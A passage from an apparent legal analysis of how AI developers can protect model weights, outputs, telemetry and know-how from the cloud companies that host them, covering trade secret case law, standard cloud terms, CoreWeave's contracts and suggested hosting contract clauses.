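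Every state allows reverse engineering, so a company can buy a competitor's product, take it apart and sell a better one, according to the ABA's *Reverse Engineering* (2017). A host might argue that it did the same when it studied a tenant's model. Its position depends on whether it promised to use the model only for the tenant's service, or the circumstances implied such a promise. The exception for reverse engineering concerns how someone acquires information and doesn't release a host from that promise.

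### European and English law

The EU's Trade Secrets Directive, also from 2016, defines a trade secret in nearly the same way and also bans uses that breach a contractual duty. It lets people study or test a product they lawfully possess, unless they have a legal duty not to extract its secrets. A commentary on distillation, *You wouldn’t steal a car or clone Claude*, notes that a contract can restrict this freedom. It also questions whether outputs can be secret when thousands of users can get them.

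The leading English case on breach of confidence is *Coco v Clark* (1968). Marco Coco had designed a moped engine and discussed it with a manufacturer, Clark, which later made a moped with a similar engine. The judge, Robert Megarry, held that a claimant must show that the information was confidential, that the recipient got it in circumstances that created a duty of confidence, and that the recipient used it without permission and to the claimant's detriment. Coco didn't get an injunction, because he hadn't shown clearly enough that his information was confidential or that Clark had used it.

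Under Megarry's test, the duty exists if a reasonable person in the recipient's place would have realised that the information was confidential. A cloud company could hardly deny that a competitor's unpublished weights meet this test, even if it never signed a confidentiality clause. The UK adopted the EU directive's rules in 2018 but kept the older action.

### Does cloud storage endanger a secret?

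A company that reveals a secret to someone with no duty to protect it can lose legal protection for that secret. Sandeen (2014), in *Lost in the Cloud*, concluded that storing information with a cloud company probably has this effect under US law, unless a written or implied agreement creates a duty of confidentiality. To avoid this result, she proposed that the law distinguish "disclosures", which end secrecy, from "mere transfers", which don't.

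In a later blog post, the lawyer Jessica Gutierrez Alm wrote that courts had not yet had a chance to settle the question. She thought the answer might depend on cloud companies' standard terms, which often disclaim liability for the loss of confidential information.

IPWatchdog's *Navigating Recent Developments in Generative AI and Trade Secret Protection* (2026) describes a recent ruling in which a court refused to treat exchanges between a man named Heppner and Claude as legally privileged. One reason was that Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to train on users' inputs and Claude's answers and to disclose them to third parties. The ruling was about privilege, but a court could apply similar reasoning to trade secrets if a developer stored its weights under standard terms that let the host use them.

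Large developers face little danger here because they negotiate their terms. Anthropic's terms with SpaceX, for example, preserve its rights in the models it runs on SpaceX's machines. A start-up that uploads a model under a cloud company's standard terms is more exposed. Salerno, writing about small businesses, warns that their trade secret suits against cloud companies are expensive and likely to fail because the businesses didn't protect their secrets well enough.

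A court probably wouldn't require a developer to use confidential computing. The law requires reasonable measures, and most inference still runs without it, so encrypting stored weights and restricting access to them should be enough. That could change if confidential computing becomes cheap and common.

### Weights, answers and measurements

The table shows how strong a developer's trade secret claim would probably be if a host used each kind of information to build a competing model.

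| Information | Is it a trade secret? | Who could claim it? | Developer's claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Almost certainly | Developer | Strong |
| Hidden reasoning and token scores | Probably, if customers can't see them | Developer | Good, but untested |
| Answers already delivered | Doubtful, though some contain customers' secrets | Usually the customer | Weak |
| Usage counts | Sometimes | Host, for sales through its own service; developer, for its own records | Depends on who collected them |
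| Telemetry | Unclear | Probably the host, for routine readings | Weak, unless the host set out to spy |

Tishler (2026) writes in *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* that the weights of leading models and the methods that produced them comfortably qualify as trade secrets. Written Description (2025), a patent law blog, says they suit trade secrecy mainly because they are easy to keep secret. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) warns that a model can destroy a trade secret by revealing it in an answer. This risk is greater for hidden instructions or training data than for weights, which can number a trillion.

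Hidden reasoning is probably protected too. Sokhansanj (2026) argues in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* that ordinary distillation is very unlikely to count as trade secret theft, because anyone with an account can get the outputs. He says the case would be different if distillers obtained full hidden reasoning or token probabilities. A host that runs the serving software already has both. In July, Sokhansanj saw no evidence that distillers had obtained either, though OpenAI later described a campaign that sought its hidden reasoning.

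Ownership is the first difficulty for answers already delivered, because developers' terms usually give the customer whatever rights exist in them. Copyright may not add much, because the US Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that a prompt alone generally isn't enough human contribution to qualify, according to Fenwick's *DeepSeek, Model Distillation, and the Future of AI IP Protection*. But a log can contain a customer's own secrets, such as a bank's rules for approving loans. If a host trained on those, the bank might have a better claim than the developer.

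The developer could argue that a large collection of answers is secret even if the individual answers aren't. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), a bot collected more than 43 million quotes from a public insurance website in four days. The Eleventh Circuit, another federal appeals court, held that taking so many could be improper even though anyone could look up a single quote. Tishler thinks a court could easily apply the same reasoning to distillation. Sokhansanj disagrees, because *Compulife* involved a proprietary database and allegations of copied code.

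Hrdy (2025), in *Trade Secrecy Meets Generative AI*, is closer to Tishler's view. She points out that courts have treated data scraping as an improper way to obtain secrets, especially when a contract prohibits it.

*Compulife* would be an awkward precedent to use against a host. Compulife owned the database that the bot copied from, whereas the host of a managed service needs no bot because it compiles the log itself, and the developer may never have seen that log. The developer would probably have to argue that the secret is the model's underlying ability and that the host had a duty not to extract it from the log. A breach of contract claim would be simpler if the contract restricts what the host can do with outputs.

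Tishler knew of no published decision on distillation as of May 2026. In February 2025 the AI company OpenEvidence sued a Canadian competitor, Pathway Medical, alleging that Pathway misappropriated trade secrets by extracting data from its AI, according to Patently-O's *OpenEvidence v. Pathway* (2025). Sokhansanj mentions a suit over jailbreaking (using prompts to defeat a model's safeguards) that the parties settled before the court reached the merits.

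Usage counts can be valuable secrets. *Trade Secrets in the Artificial Intelligence Era* lists sales, cost and price data among the things the law can protect. But a host that sells a developer's model through its own service is recording its own sales, so the developer would struggle to claim those figures as its secret. The developer would have a better claim to plans it shared in confidence, such as how many chips it will need next year.

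Telemetry is harder to classify because it comes from the host's own equipment. The closest precedent may be *du Pont v. Christopher* (1970), in which photographers flew over a half-built chemical plant and took pictures that could reveal a secret process. A federal appeals court held that taking the pictures was improper even though the photographers hadn't trespassed. By analogy, a host could lawfully read a meter to calculate a bill, but it might break the law if it put a probe beside a chip to work out the design of a tenant's model.

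### Suppliers and partners who misused access

No court appears to have ruled against a cloud company for copying a tenant's model. The most similar cases concern a contractor, a supplier and an investor.

| Case | Defendant's role | Amount | Latest development found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epic Systems v. Tata Consultancy Services | Contractor for Epic's customer | $280 million | Further appeal decided in June 2025 |
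| Syntel v. TriZetto | TriZetto's subcontractor | $236.9 million | Syntel's parent company has said it will appeal |
| Zunum Aero v. Boeing | Investor in Zunum | $81.2 million | Appeals court refused a rehearing in August 2026 |

Epic makes software for medical records. A consultant at Tata, an Indian technology company, posed as an employee of Epic's customer Kaiser Permanente and downloaded thousands of documents over two years, according to AIPLA's *Tata Wins Trim of $420 Million Judgment in Trade Secrets Case* (2020). Tata used them to write a comparison between Epic's product and its own. Yoo's article on trade secret remedies, *Syntel v. TriZetto* (2025), describes evidence that Tata used this comparison to find gaps in its product and pursue one of Epic's largest customers.

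According to the Seventh Circuit's *Epic Systems Corporation v. Tata Consultancy Services Limited* (2025), the jury awarded Epic $940 million, which the trial judge reduced to $420 million. The appeals court upheld $140 million in compensation but found the punitive damages unconstitutionally high. *7th Circ. Won't Cut $140M Punitive Damages Award In IP Fight* (Lidgett, 2023) reports that the court let a reduced punitive award of $140 million stand in 2023.

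Syntel's position was closer to that of a host, because it had received TriZetto's secrets legitimately, under a services contract. TriZetto makes software for health insurers. After one of Syntel's competitors bought TriZetto, Syntel ended the contract but kept using the secrets to compete. Yoo reports that Syntel destroyed documents and computers during the lawsuit. A court-ordered examination found that Syntel had been building a store of TriZetto's secrets for future projects.

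Syntel argued that its contract with TriZetto allowed this, but it lost. Although the companies had deleted a clause that stopped Syntel from competing, the contract still barred Syntel from commercially exploiting TriZetto's data, according to IP Update's *No Lost Value Damages Despite Trade Secret Misappropriation*. Similarly, a host could be free to build competing models but have no right to use its tenant's secrets to do so.

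The first jury awarded TriZetto over $850 million, but in 2023 an appeals court upheld only Syntel's liability and ordered a new trial on damages. TriZetto then showed that it had cut its prices to keep customers because Syntel was using TriZetto's secrets to offer a cheaper service. The second jury awarded nearly $70 million for those price cuts (Faegre Drinker, *Federal Court Approves Flexible Damages Approach in $70 Million Trade-Secret Verdict*, 2026).

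In March 2026 the judge set punitive damages at twice that amount and ordered Syntel to pay $236.9 million in all, according to Atos' *Decision of the US District Court* (2026). Atos, Syntel's parent company, has said it will appeal the amended final judgment, Reuters reported in *Atos Says NY Court Ordered Syntel To Pay $236.9 Million To Cognizant/Trizetto*.

Boeing's case is relevant to hosts that also invest in their tenants, as Amazon and Google do. Boeing invested in Zunum, an electric-aircraft start-up, and signed a confidentiality agreement as part of the deal. According to the Ninth Circuit (2025), a jury found that Boeing had misused 11 of 19 alleged trade secrets. The jury also found that Boeing had interfered with Zunum's talks with another potential investor, Safran.

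The trial judge overturned the verdict, partly because he thought Zunum hadn't identified its secrets specifically enough. The appeals court disagreed and restored the $81.2 million award, as Knobbe Martens' *Startups, Trade Secrets, and Aerospace* reports. In August 2026 it refused to rehear the case, according to IPWatchdog's *Ninth Circuit Rejects Boeing’s Bid to Rehear Appeal of Trade Secret Loss* (2026). A developer that accused its host would also have to say exactly what the host took, which is easy for a weights file but hard for know-how.

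### When the gain is a general lesson

A host may gain knowledge that it can't give back. For example, an engineer who sees a tenant's training records might learn only that a certain expensive method doesn't work. The host could then save a lot of money by avoiding that method, without copying a file or releasing anything that resembles the tenant's model.

The Epic case helps a developer in this position. Tata's comparison was an analysis of Epic's software, not a copy of it, and the Seventh Circuit let the jury value Tata's head start by the "avoided cost", which is what Tata would have spent to produce the comparison honestly. Yoo describes a similar Third Circuit decision, which upheld an award of about $8.8 million against a Chinese glassmaker that had begun designing a factory around stolen technical information.

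The Second Circuit, whose territory includes New York, was less generous in the Syntel case, cancelling a $285 million award for the research costs Syntel had avoided. TriZetto's secrets had kept their value and an injunction already barred Syntel from using them, so the court considered the extra money punishment rather than compensation. The Seventh and Fifth Circuits still allow such awards, according to Farella Braun + Martel's *Recovering Avoided Costs as Damages (Part 2)*, so a developer has reason to choose carefully where it sues.

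Suppose a host saves $1 billion in research by using a tenant's secrets, and the tenant can prove only $20 million in lost profits. A jury could award the full $1 billion under the Seventh Circuit's approach, but compensation might stop at $20 million under the Second Circuit's. Federal law limits punitive damages to twice the compensation, so in that case the host would owe at most $60 million, apart from legal costs. It would still be $940 million better off if it kept benefiting from what it had learned.

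But the Second Circuit limited its ruling to the facts of the case. It said that plaintiffs might still recover avoided costs, depending partly on whether a court could stop the defendant from profiting in future. A developer could argue that an injunction can't make engineers forget what they learned, so the host should pay the research costs it avoided.

Yoo worries that companies could exploit the ruling. A host might keep a stolen secret to itself to preserve the secret's value, and store every copy in the United States to make an injunction look sufficient. It could also tell the owner about the theft and wait for the three-year time limit to expire, since the owner would have little money to gain by suing. He acknowledges that these possibilities are only theoretical so far.

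An injunction can sometimes do more than ban copying. In *General Electric v. Sung* (1994), which Yoo cites, a judge barred a company from making an entire class of products for seven years because he couldn't rely on the company to "unlearn" the secret. A similar order could force a host to withdraw a model, but the developer would first have to connect the model to the secret. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* notes that even the heads of leading AI companies say they don't fully understand how their models work. That makes it hard to show that a particular stolen file produced a particular ability.

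The EU directive may be more useful here because its ban extends to goods whose design or production significantly benefits from a secret that someone used unlawfully. A model a host built with a tenant's know-how could meet that description, but it isn't clear whether a model counts as goods if customers only use it online.

Knowledge in people's heads is harder still to protect. Under the Ninth Circuit's jury instruction, facts that an employee memorised can be trade secrets, but the employee's skills and talents can't. In June 2026 a federal judge dismissed xAI's suit against OpenAI over poached staff for the second time. She ruled that asking a new employee about past work doesn't amount to encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). A host's engineer who has helped a tenant speed up its model can therefore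 take general experience to the next project. The law may bar the engineer from reusing the tenant's specific method, but a court would have to distinguish that method from general experience.

### Privacy, hacking and competition law

Other laws cover parts of the problem, but most don't protect the developer directly. The US Stored Communications Act generally bars companies that offer communication or computing services to the public from disclosing the contents of customers' messages to outsiders. It does little to stop a company from using those contents itself. It also allows a company to share usage records with other businesses if the records contain no message text.

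Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a host that handles personal data for a customer may use it only on the customer's instructions. To train its own model on the data, the host would need its own legal basis. Regulators can fine companies up to 4% of their worldwide turnover for serious violations. But the regulation protects the people the data describes, so it wouldn't apply to a coding session that contained no personal data, even though the host might want to use that session.

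The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies more readily to a customer who uses false accounts than to a host. As Sokhansanj explains, the Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that the law concerns whether someone was allowed into a given part of a computer system, not why they went there. An administrator who had permission to open a log probably wouldn't break the law by passing it to an AI team.

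The Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) questions whether this law and trade secret law can withstand large campaigns by foreign states. It supports a bill in Congress to deter such campaigns, but recommends a narrower definition of model extraction. The bill mainly responds to foreign distillation, so it would probably give a developer little help against an American host.

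Competition law could restrict what a host does with usage data that trade secret law does not protect. In 2022 Amazon promised the European Commission that its retail business would stop using private data about independent sellers on its marketplace to compete with them. For the services it covers, the EU's Digital Markets Act bars large platforms from using non-public data from their business users to compete with those users. If applied to cloud hosting, this rule could stop a host from using a tenant's usage figures to plan a rival model, even if those figures are not a trade secret.

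US antitrust law has no equivalent to the rule in the EU's Digital Markets Act. A developer would generally have to show that the host had monopoly power, or was close to gaining it, and had used the information to exclude competitors. Even in the EU, that rule covered no cloud service in November 2025, when the Commission began investigating whether to extend it to Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds.

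## What should a hosting contract say?

A hosting contract should forbid the host from using anything it learns from the developer's model except to run that model, and it should let an independent auditor check that the host complies. The standard terms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft fall well short of this. Their bans on training rival models with AI outputs mostly bind customers, and Microsoft's terms let employees reuse whatever they remember. Large developers can negotiate better terms. OpenAI got much stricter ones from CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs, and CoreWeave published a redacted copy of that contract in a US securities filing.

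### Standard cloud terms

The table shows what each company promises its cloud customers. Amazon's terms come from the AWS customer agreement, updated in June 2026, and the AWS service terms, updated in May. A newer version of the service terms dates from October, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks such documents. Google's confidentiality rule comes from its agreement with US government customers.

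| Subject | Amazon | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Binds only the customer | Binds whichever company receives the information | Binds both, for five years after they receive most information |
| Customer's content | Amazon may use it only to provide or maintain its services, or to obey the law | Google may not train models on it without permission | Microsoft's generative AI services may not train foundation models on it without instructions |
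| Service data | Amazon may use it to improve its services, but may not use data tied to an account to compete with the customer | Google doesn't count resource names, attributes and labels as customer data | Microsoft leaves most limits to a separate data protection addendum |

AWS also promises not to use a customer's content to compete with the customer's products. This helps a developer that rents machines, because the developer is the customer and its weights are its content. It helps much less with Bedrock, where the customer is the bank or software company that uses the model. If Amazon trained a rival to Claude on a bank's conversations, it would be competing with Anthropic, not with the bank. Amazon would still be breaking its promise to use the bank's content only to provide the service, but AWS's customer agreement gives outsiders such as Anthropic no general right to enforce it.

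Terms for particular services can also weaken the general promise. With Amazon Connect, a call-centre product, AWS may use content that contains no personal data to improve its own AI unless the customer opts out.

Amazon and Microsoft both forbid customers to use their AI services to create training data for similar models, and the developers whose models they sell add their own bans. Anthropic's terms in AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* forbid the customer to train competing models, and Microsoft's *Model Specific Terms* contain a similar ban from Black Forest Labs, which makes image models. None of these clauses restricts the host.

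In 2026 Microsoft banned companies that host its Office, Project and Visio products from using them to train AI models, according to SAMexpert, a software licensing consultancy. A developer could ask Microsoft for the same protection when Microsoft hosts its model.

### Two contracts from CoreWeave

CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI, signed in May 2025, covers machines on which OpenAI installs its own software. CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with Meta, from the same year, gives CoreWeave more freedom.

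| Subject | OpenAI's contract | Meta's contract |
|---|---|---|
| Performance statistics | CoreWeave may collect only those about its own service, such as uptime, error rates and capacity use | CoreWeave owns them and may use them for any internal business purpose, if they don't identify Meta or its confidential information |
| Stored data | CoreWeave must follow a zero-retention policy | CoreWeave deletes data on request after the contract ends |
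| Liability for breach of confidentiality | No cap | No cap, but breaches of the data and security sections don't count |
| Liability for security failures | Capped | Capped |
| Subcontractors | OpenAI approves those that do core work, except CoreWeave's affiliates | Meta approves all of them |

The difference in the terms on statistics matters most for capability leakage. Under Meta's terms, a host with an AI division could perhaps use anonymised readings to learn how large training runs behave. Under OpenAI's terms, the statistics must not be enough to reveal any of OpenAI's data or confidential information. CoreWeave doesn't sell a rival to ChatGPT, so it probably gave up little by agreeing to this.

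OpenAI's contract also forbids CoreWeave from reverse-engineering OpenAI's software or trying to derive its underlying algorithms. The published text doesn't expressly ban training on OpenAI's data, but its general ban on using that data would already rule this out. It also doesn't provide for third-party audits or agreed damages. The passages CoreWeave redacted may contain more terms.

### Microsoft's licence from OpenAI

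A developer can deliberately transfer its technology to a host under different rules for different parts, as OpenAI did in its licence to Microsoft. In October 2025 the companies separated research methods from models and products. OpenAI (2025) defined research methods as the confidential methods used to develop models and systems, and included models meant only for research or internal use. The definition excludes architecture, weights, and the code for inference and fine-tuning, and Microsoft kept its rights to all of these.

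| Subject | October 2025 agreement | April 2026 amendment, as announced |
|---|---|---|
| Research methods | Microsoft's rights last through 2030, or until experts verify artificial general intelligence (AGI) if that comes first | Not mentioned |
| Models and products | Rights last through 2032 and include models developed after AGI | Rights still last through 2032, but are no longer exclusive |
| Use of OpenAI's technology to develop AGI | Compute thresholds apply until OpenAI declares AGI | Not mentioned |
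| Where OpenAI may sell its products | Only on Azure for most products sold through an interface for software developers | Any cloud |

It makes sense for the rights to research methods to end first, since a good method stays useful longer than any one model's weights. But Microsoft's engineers will still know OpenAI's methods when those rights end. It's unclear from the announcements whether the engineers may keep using the methods, or whether Microsoft may keep models it built with them.

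The compute thresholds would make little sense unless Microsoft could use OpenAI's technology in its own models. OpenAI gave no figures, but described the thresholds as significantly larger than the systems used to train leading models at the time. If they are upper limits, they probably left Microsoft free to build models as large as the leading ones of that period. A compute limit is easier to check than a ban on using a method, because chip purchases and power use leave records. But it does little to stop imitation, since a distilled model can be small.

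For leakage, the main change in OpenAI (2026) is that the licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI could give other hosts similar rights, and the weights could leak from any new licensee that holds a copy. Under the amendment, OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft also no longer depend on OpenAI's technological progress, so the companies have less money at stake in deciding when AGI has arrived. The date would still matter for the research methods if the October terms remain in force.

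### What each clause can do

A developer that doesn't want to license its technology needs clauses that prevent a transfer. The table lists the main ones.

| Clause | Leak it addresses | How a breach might show | What the host may object to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad definition of confidential information | Outputs, telemetry and know-how | Host's documents discuss the size or design of the tenant's model | It owns the measurements of its own machines |
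| Purpose limit | Misuse of legitimate access | Someone opens records without a support request | It needs data to plan capacity |
| Ban on training and distillation | Imitation from logs | Developer's watermark appears in the host's model | It may find the developer's text on the web |
| Limit on remembered knowledge | Know-how in employees' heads | Seldom, unless an employee reports it | It can't make engineers forget |
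| Separation of staff | Know-how reaching the host's AI team | Staff records show one person on both projects | It has few specialists |
| Retention limit | Large stores of outputs | An auditor finds old records | It needs logs to investigate misuse |
| Attestation | Copying of weights in use | An attestation fails or is missing | It slows machines and complicates repairs |
| Third-party audit | All of these leaks | Records have gaps, or the host refuses access | The auditor might see other tenants' secrets |
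| Breach notice | Theft by employees or outsiders | The developer hears about it from someone else | Early reports may be wrong |
| Government demands | Forced disclosure | Perhaps only after a secrecy order ends | The law may forbid a warning |
| Subcontractors | Leaks through suppliers and sister companies | An unapproved company appears in access records | Approval delays repairs |
| Deletion on exit | Leftover copies | Someone recovers data from a reused disk | Wiping keeps machines idle |
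| Agreed damages | Any misuse that would otherwise pay | Applies once the developer proves another breach | Its liability could be very large |

### Information and purpose

Many confidentiality clauses protect what one company discloses to the other, but a developer doesn't really disclose its power consumption. CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI also covers information that a company obtains "through inspection or observation". A developer's contract could go further and cover everything the host receives, measures or infers while providing the service, including any estimate, dataset or model it derives from this information.

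The purpose limit should list what the host may use telemetry for, such as billing, repairs, safety and capacity planning. It should forbid the host from estimating the model's size or training compute, and from sharing readings with its own AI team. The developer should also keep secrets out of resource names and tags, which AWS doesn't treat as the customer's content. For example, a cluster named after an unreleased two-trillion-parameter model could reveal the model's existence and size.

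The usual exception for independent development differs between contracts. Under the Meta contract, CoreWeave may use information that it developed without breaching any obligation. The OpenAI contract also requires that CoreWeave developed the information without using or accessing OpenAI's. This stricter condition gives a host a reason to keep its AI team away from the tenant's data, because engineers who have seen the data can't easily claim that they worked independently.

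The duty of confidentiality should last as long as the information remains secret. Garrett, Murnane and Krachie (2026), in *The Risk of Expiring NDAs to Trade Secret Status Under the DTSA*, warn that information may lose its trade secret status if the duty ends after a fixed term. Microsoft's standard five-year term could therefore be a problem for a training method that stays useful for longer.

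### Training bans and draft models

A training ban has to cover distillation without preventing the host from doing its job. Carta's *AI clauses in NDAs* criticises clauses that prohibit putting confidential information into any AI model for any purpose, including inference. Read literally, such a clause would stop a host from running the model it was hired to run. Carta describes a shift towards clauses that restrict only training and fine-tuning.

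A hosting contract should address the ways a host could use the developer's model to help build another one, such as grading the other model's answers, writing test questions or filtering training data. A suitable ban might read: "The host may not use the model, its outputs, its token scores or customers' prompts to train, evaluate or improve any other model." This would also cover a host that discards the model's answers and keeps only the prompts.

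Draft models, which speed up a larger model by predicting its next tokens, need an exception. The developer could let the host train a draft model on live traffic under four conditions:

- The draft model may work only with the developer's model.
- The host must delete token scores once it has used them for training.
- The host may not use the draft model as a teacher or as the starting point for another model.
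- The host must delete the draft model when it stops serving the developer's model.

The developer should also get a list of all draft models and their sizes. A draft model with 200 billion parameters would need an explanation, because a large draft model is too slow to save time.

The host could reasonably object that its ordinary web data will contain some of the developer's outputs. The contract can therefore limit the ban to data the host obtains through the hosting service, and cover outputs from elsewhere in a separate clause.

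### What employees remember

A residuals clause lets a company use general information that its employees retain in their "unaided memory", despite the confidentiality terms. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2017) explains that the case for such a clause is that people can't easily separate what they learned from one business partner from what they already knew. Without some protection, a host might worry that every engineer who had helped a tenant could expose it to a lawsuit.

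But a broad residuals clause can undo much of the rest of the contract. Suppose a host's chip specialist helps a developer and learns a way to arrange calculations that halves the memory a model needs. The method is confidential, and the purpose limit forbids the host to use it elsewhere. Under a broad residuals clause, the specialist could still rebuild it from memory for the host's own model the next day. Wyrick Robbins' *Nondisclosure Agreements*, another law firm's guide, warns that a broad clause could undermine the entire agreement or destroy trade secret protection.

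A reseller's copy of Microsoft's standard customer agreement contains a broad clause about information that employees remember. Neither company has to restrict the work of employees who have seen the other's confidential information. If the employees use what they remember to develop products, there is no liability under the agreement or trade secret law. A developer that accepts this clause therefore also gives up much of the protection that trade secret law would otherwise provide. Venable (2018) describes a similar clause that doesn't even prohibit deliberate memorisation.

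The best solution for a developer is to delete the residuals clause. If the host insists on keeping it, the developer can limit it to general skills and exclude architectures, training methods and the results of failed experiments. The developer can also add a ban on deliberate memorisation and a statement that the clause licenses no trade secrets. Morgan Lewis' *Residuals Clauses vs Feedback Licenses* (2025) notes that such clauses typically exclude written or recorded material, but that companies often disagree about what "unaided memory" means.

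A hosting contract should distinguish what people remember from what models retain, as Terms.Law's *AI In NDAs* (2025) does. Otherwise, a host might argue that an AI system that learned from a tenant's files merely remembers them as an engineer would, though a model can retain far more.

Feedback clauses can also expose a developer's know-how. Amazon and Google are free to use customers' suggestions about their services, and Microsoft doesn't treat volunteered suggestions as confidential. A developer's engineer who explains how a chip's software could run an unusual model faster may reveal what is unusual about the model. The developer can exclude its confidential information from the feedback clause, or let only a few trained employees make suggestions.

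### Checking the host's conduct

Separating staff is the most direct protection for know-how. The contract could name the engineers who may see the tenant's systems and bar them from working on competing models for, say, a year afterwards. Such a term would conflict with Microsoft's residuals clause, under which neither company has to restrict employees' assignments. A host with only a dozen people who understand a chip well may refuse a full year, but a shorter period would still protect plans for the next model.

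The audit clause in Microsoft's standard agreement, which lets Microsoft audit its customers, is a good starting point for a clause that lets a developer audit its host. With 30 days' notice, Microsoft may check that a customer has paid for its software, and it may use an independent auditor. If unlicensed use is 5% or more of the total, the customer must pay for the audit and buy the missing licences at 125% of the normal price.

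Thirty days would give a dishonest host time to alter its records, so the developer should also require access logs that nobody can change without leaving a trace. The auditor could report only whether the host complied, which would protect other tenants' secrets. CoreWeave's contract lets OpenAI test CoreWeave's security and ask about its standards, but neither right would let OpenAI see whether somebody had opened its data.

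The definition of a breach also matters. Under OpenAI's contract, a security incident occurs when an "unauthorized party" obtains or accesses confidential information. A host might argue that its own engineer was authorised, even if the engineer misused the data. OpenAI is still protected because CoreWeave must separately report any use that violates the confidentiality terms. Meta's definition includes unauthorised use.

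A host can promise to disclose no more than the law requires when it receives a government demand, to warn the developer where the law allows it, and to help the developer challenge the demand, but it can't promise to refuse every demand. CoreWeave, for example, agreed to help OpenAI seek a protective order. If only the developer controls the decryption keys, the government may have to approach the developer as well.

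A host's affiliates need the same scrutiny as its outside contractors. CoreWeave may pass work to its affiliates without OpenAI's approval, which would be dangerous if one of them were a competing AI laboratory. The developer also needs the right to end the contract if a competitor buys the host. CoreWeave's contract requires OpenAI's consent to at least some changes of control, though OpenAI can't withhold it unreasonably.

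When the contract ends, the host should delete weights, logs, backups and anything it derived from them. If CoreWeave ends its contract with OpenAI because OpenAI broke it, CoreWeave must remove OpenAI's technology from servers before selling or reassigning them. Deleting stored data doesn't remove it from models already trained on it, and Bloomberg Government's *Trade Secrets Risk Exiting a One-Way Door* (2026) points out that there is no reliable way to withdraw information fully from most language models. The contract should therefore require the host to delete any model it trained in breach of the ban.

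### Agreed damages

Standard limits on liability make breaches cheap for the provider. AWS normally caps its liability at the fees the customer paid for the service in the previous 12 months, and excludes the value of the customer's content. If a start-up pays $2 million a year to store a model that cost $50 million to train, it could recover at most $2 million, and nothing for the value of the model. For a tenant that pays $3.1 billion a month, as Anthropic will pay SpaceX, the same cap would be about $37 billion.

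Microsoft's standard agreement does not cap liability for most breaches of confidentiality or for wilful misconduct, but it keeps the 12-month cap for claims about customer data unless another exception applies. CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI leaves liability for confidentiality breaches uncapped but caps it for security failures, so the outcome of a dispute could depend on whether the host misused the weights or only failed to protect them.

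Even unlimited liability helps only if the developer can prove its loss. Proving it is a particular problem in New York, whose courts both CoreWeave contracts specify, because the federal appeals court there has been reluctant to make a company pay for the research costs it avoided. A hosting contract can address this by counting those costs as damages.

Whether that would deter the host depends on the chance of getting caught:

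expected payment = d × D

Suppose a host saves $1 billion by misusing a developer's model, and the contract sets damages for that breach at $1 billion. If the developer has a 25% chance of proving the breach, the host can expect to pay $250 million, which leaves it an expected gain of $750 million. The agreed damages would have to be at least $4 billion to remove that gain, and courts generally refuse to enforce a sum that looks like a penalty instead of a reasonable estimate of the loss. An audit that raised the chance of proof to 75% would triple the expected payment without requiring larger damages that a court might refuse to enforce.

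### A cluster owned by a rival, and a managed service

A developer that sells its model through a host's managed service might need quite a different contract from one that rents 100,000 GPUs from a company that trains a competing model, much as Anthropic does with SpaceX.

| Clause | Rented cluster | Managed model service |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and outputs | Host may not read the tenant's memory or traffic | Host may use them only to serve customers and investigate misuse |
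| Telemetry | Host may install only the meters on an agreed list | Host's AI team may not see usage counts; developer gets a copy |
| Weights | Developer releases the key only after a valid attestation | Host may not run the model for its own purposes |
| Draft models | Host trains none | Host may train them only to speed up the developer's model |
| Staff | Named technicians may enter; the AI team may not | Reviewers and serving engineers stay off rival models for a year |
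| Audit | Machines, meters and maintenance records | Log access, training records and the list of draft models |
| Exit | Auditor confirms the wipe before the host reuses machines | Host deletes weights, draft models and its own logs |

Suppose a technician attaches a current probe to the cluster to investigate a power fault. The probe's readings could also reveal when the developer trains a model. Because the probe isn't on the agreed list, installing it without permission is a breach, and the developer doesn't have to prove that anyone on the host's AI team saw the readings. An auditor could find the probe during an inspection or in the maintenance records.

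The host will probably object most to the final wipe. At SpaceX's original price, which works out to roughly $128 per GPU per day, leaving 100,000 GPUs idle would cost about $13 million a day. The developer could offer to pay for two days of wiping, which would be cheap compared with the value of its weights.

If the host of the managed service releases a new model and a test finds the developer's watermark in the model's answers, the host may have broken the training ban, or it may have trained on text that customers published. The contract could make a positive result at an agreed false-alarm rate, such as one in 1,000, enough to start an audit but not to prove a breach. The host would then have to show the auditor where its training data came from. If it had destroyed those records, the contract could require it to pay the agreed damages unless it proved it had complied.

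### Bargaining when computing power is scarce

A developer that urgently needs chips, as Anthropic did when it turned to SpaceX, may not get all these terms. A 90-day notice period gives the developer little leverage if no other host has enough machines, and it also lets the host threaten to end the contract.

Large customers have more power than this suggests, because hosts also depend on them. In March 2025 OpenAI signed a contract with CoreWeave worth up to $11.9 billion and agreed to take $350 million of CoreWeave's stock (CoreWeave, 2025). By September their contracts totalled about $22.4 billion (CoreWeave, 2025). OpenAI's size probably helped it get strict limits on statistics, but size doesn't explain everything, since Meta is also an enormous customer and accepted looser terms.

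The developer should start with the clauses that barely burden an honest host. A training ban, a purpose limit and the removal of a residuals clause use no chips and delay no repairs, so a host that resists them reveals something useful about its plans. Attestation, audits and long staff restrictions burden the host more, and the developer may have to pay for them or accept a longer commitment in return.

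A developer with weak terms could also reduce its risk by running only older models on a rival's cluster and training new ones elsewhere, if it has enough capacity. It can ask for better terms each time it expands the contract, when the host wants something too. Anthropic and SpaceX changed their agreement more than once in 2026, so a host that refuses a clause in May might accept it by October.

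A small developer will often have to accept standard terms, but it can compare hosts' terms before choosing one and ask for a short amendment that forbids competing use and removes the residuals clause. If the host refuses, the developer can keep its most valuable weights off the host's machines.

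## What does this mean for the spread of dangerous capabilities?

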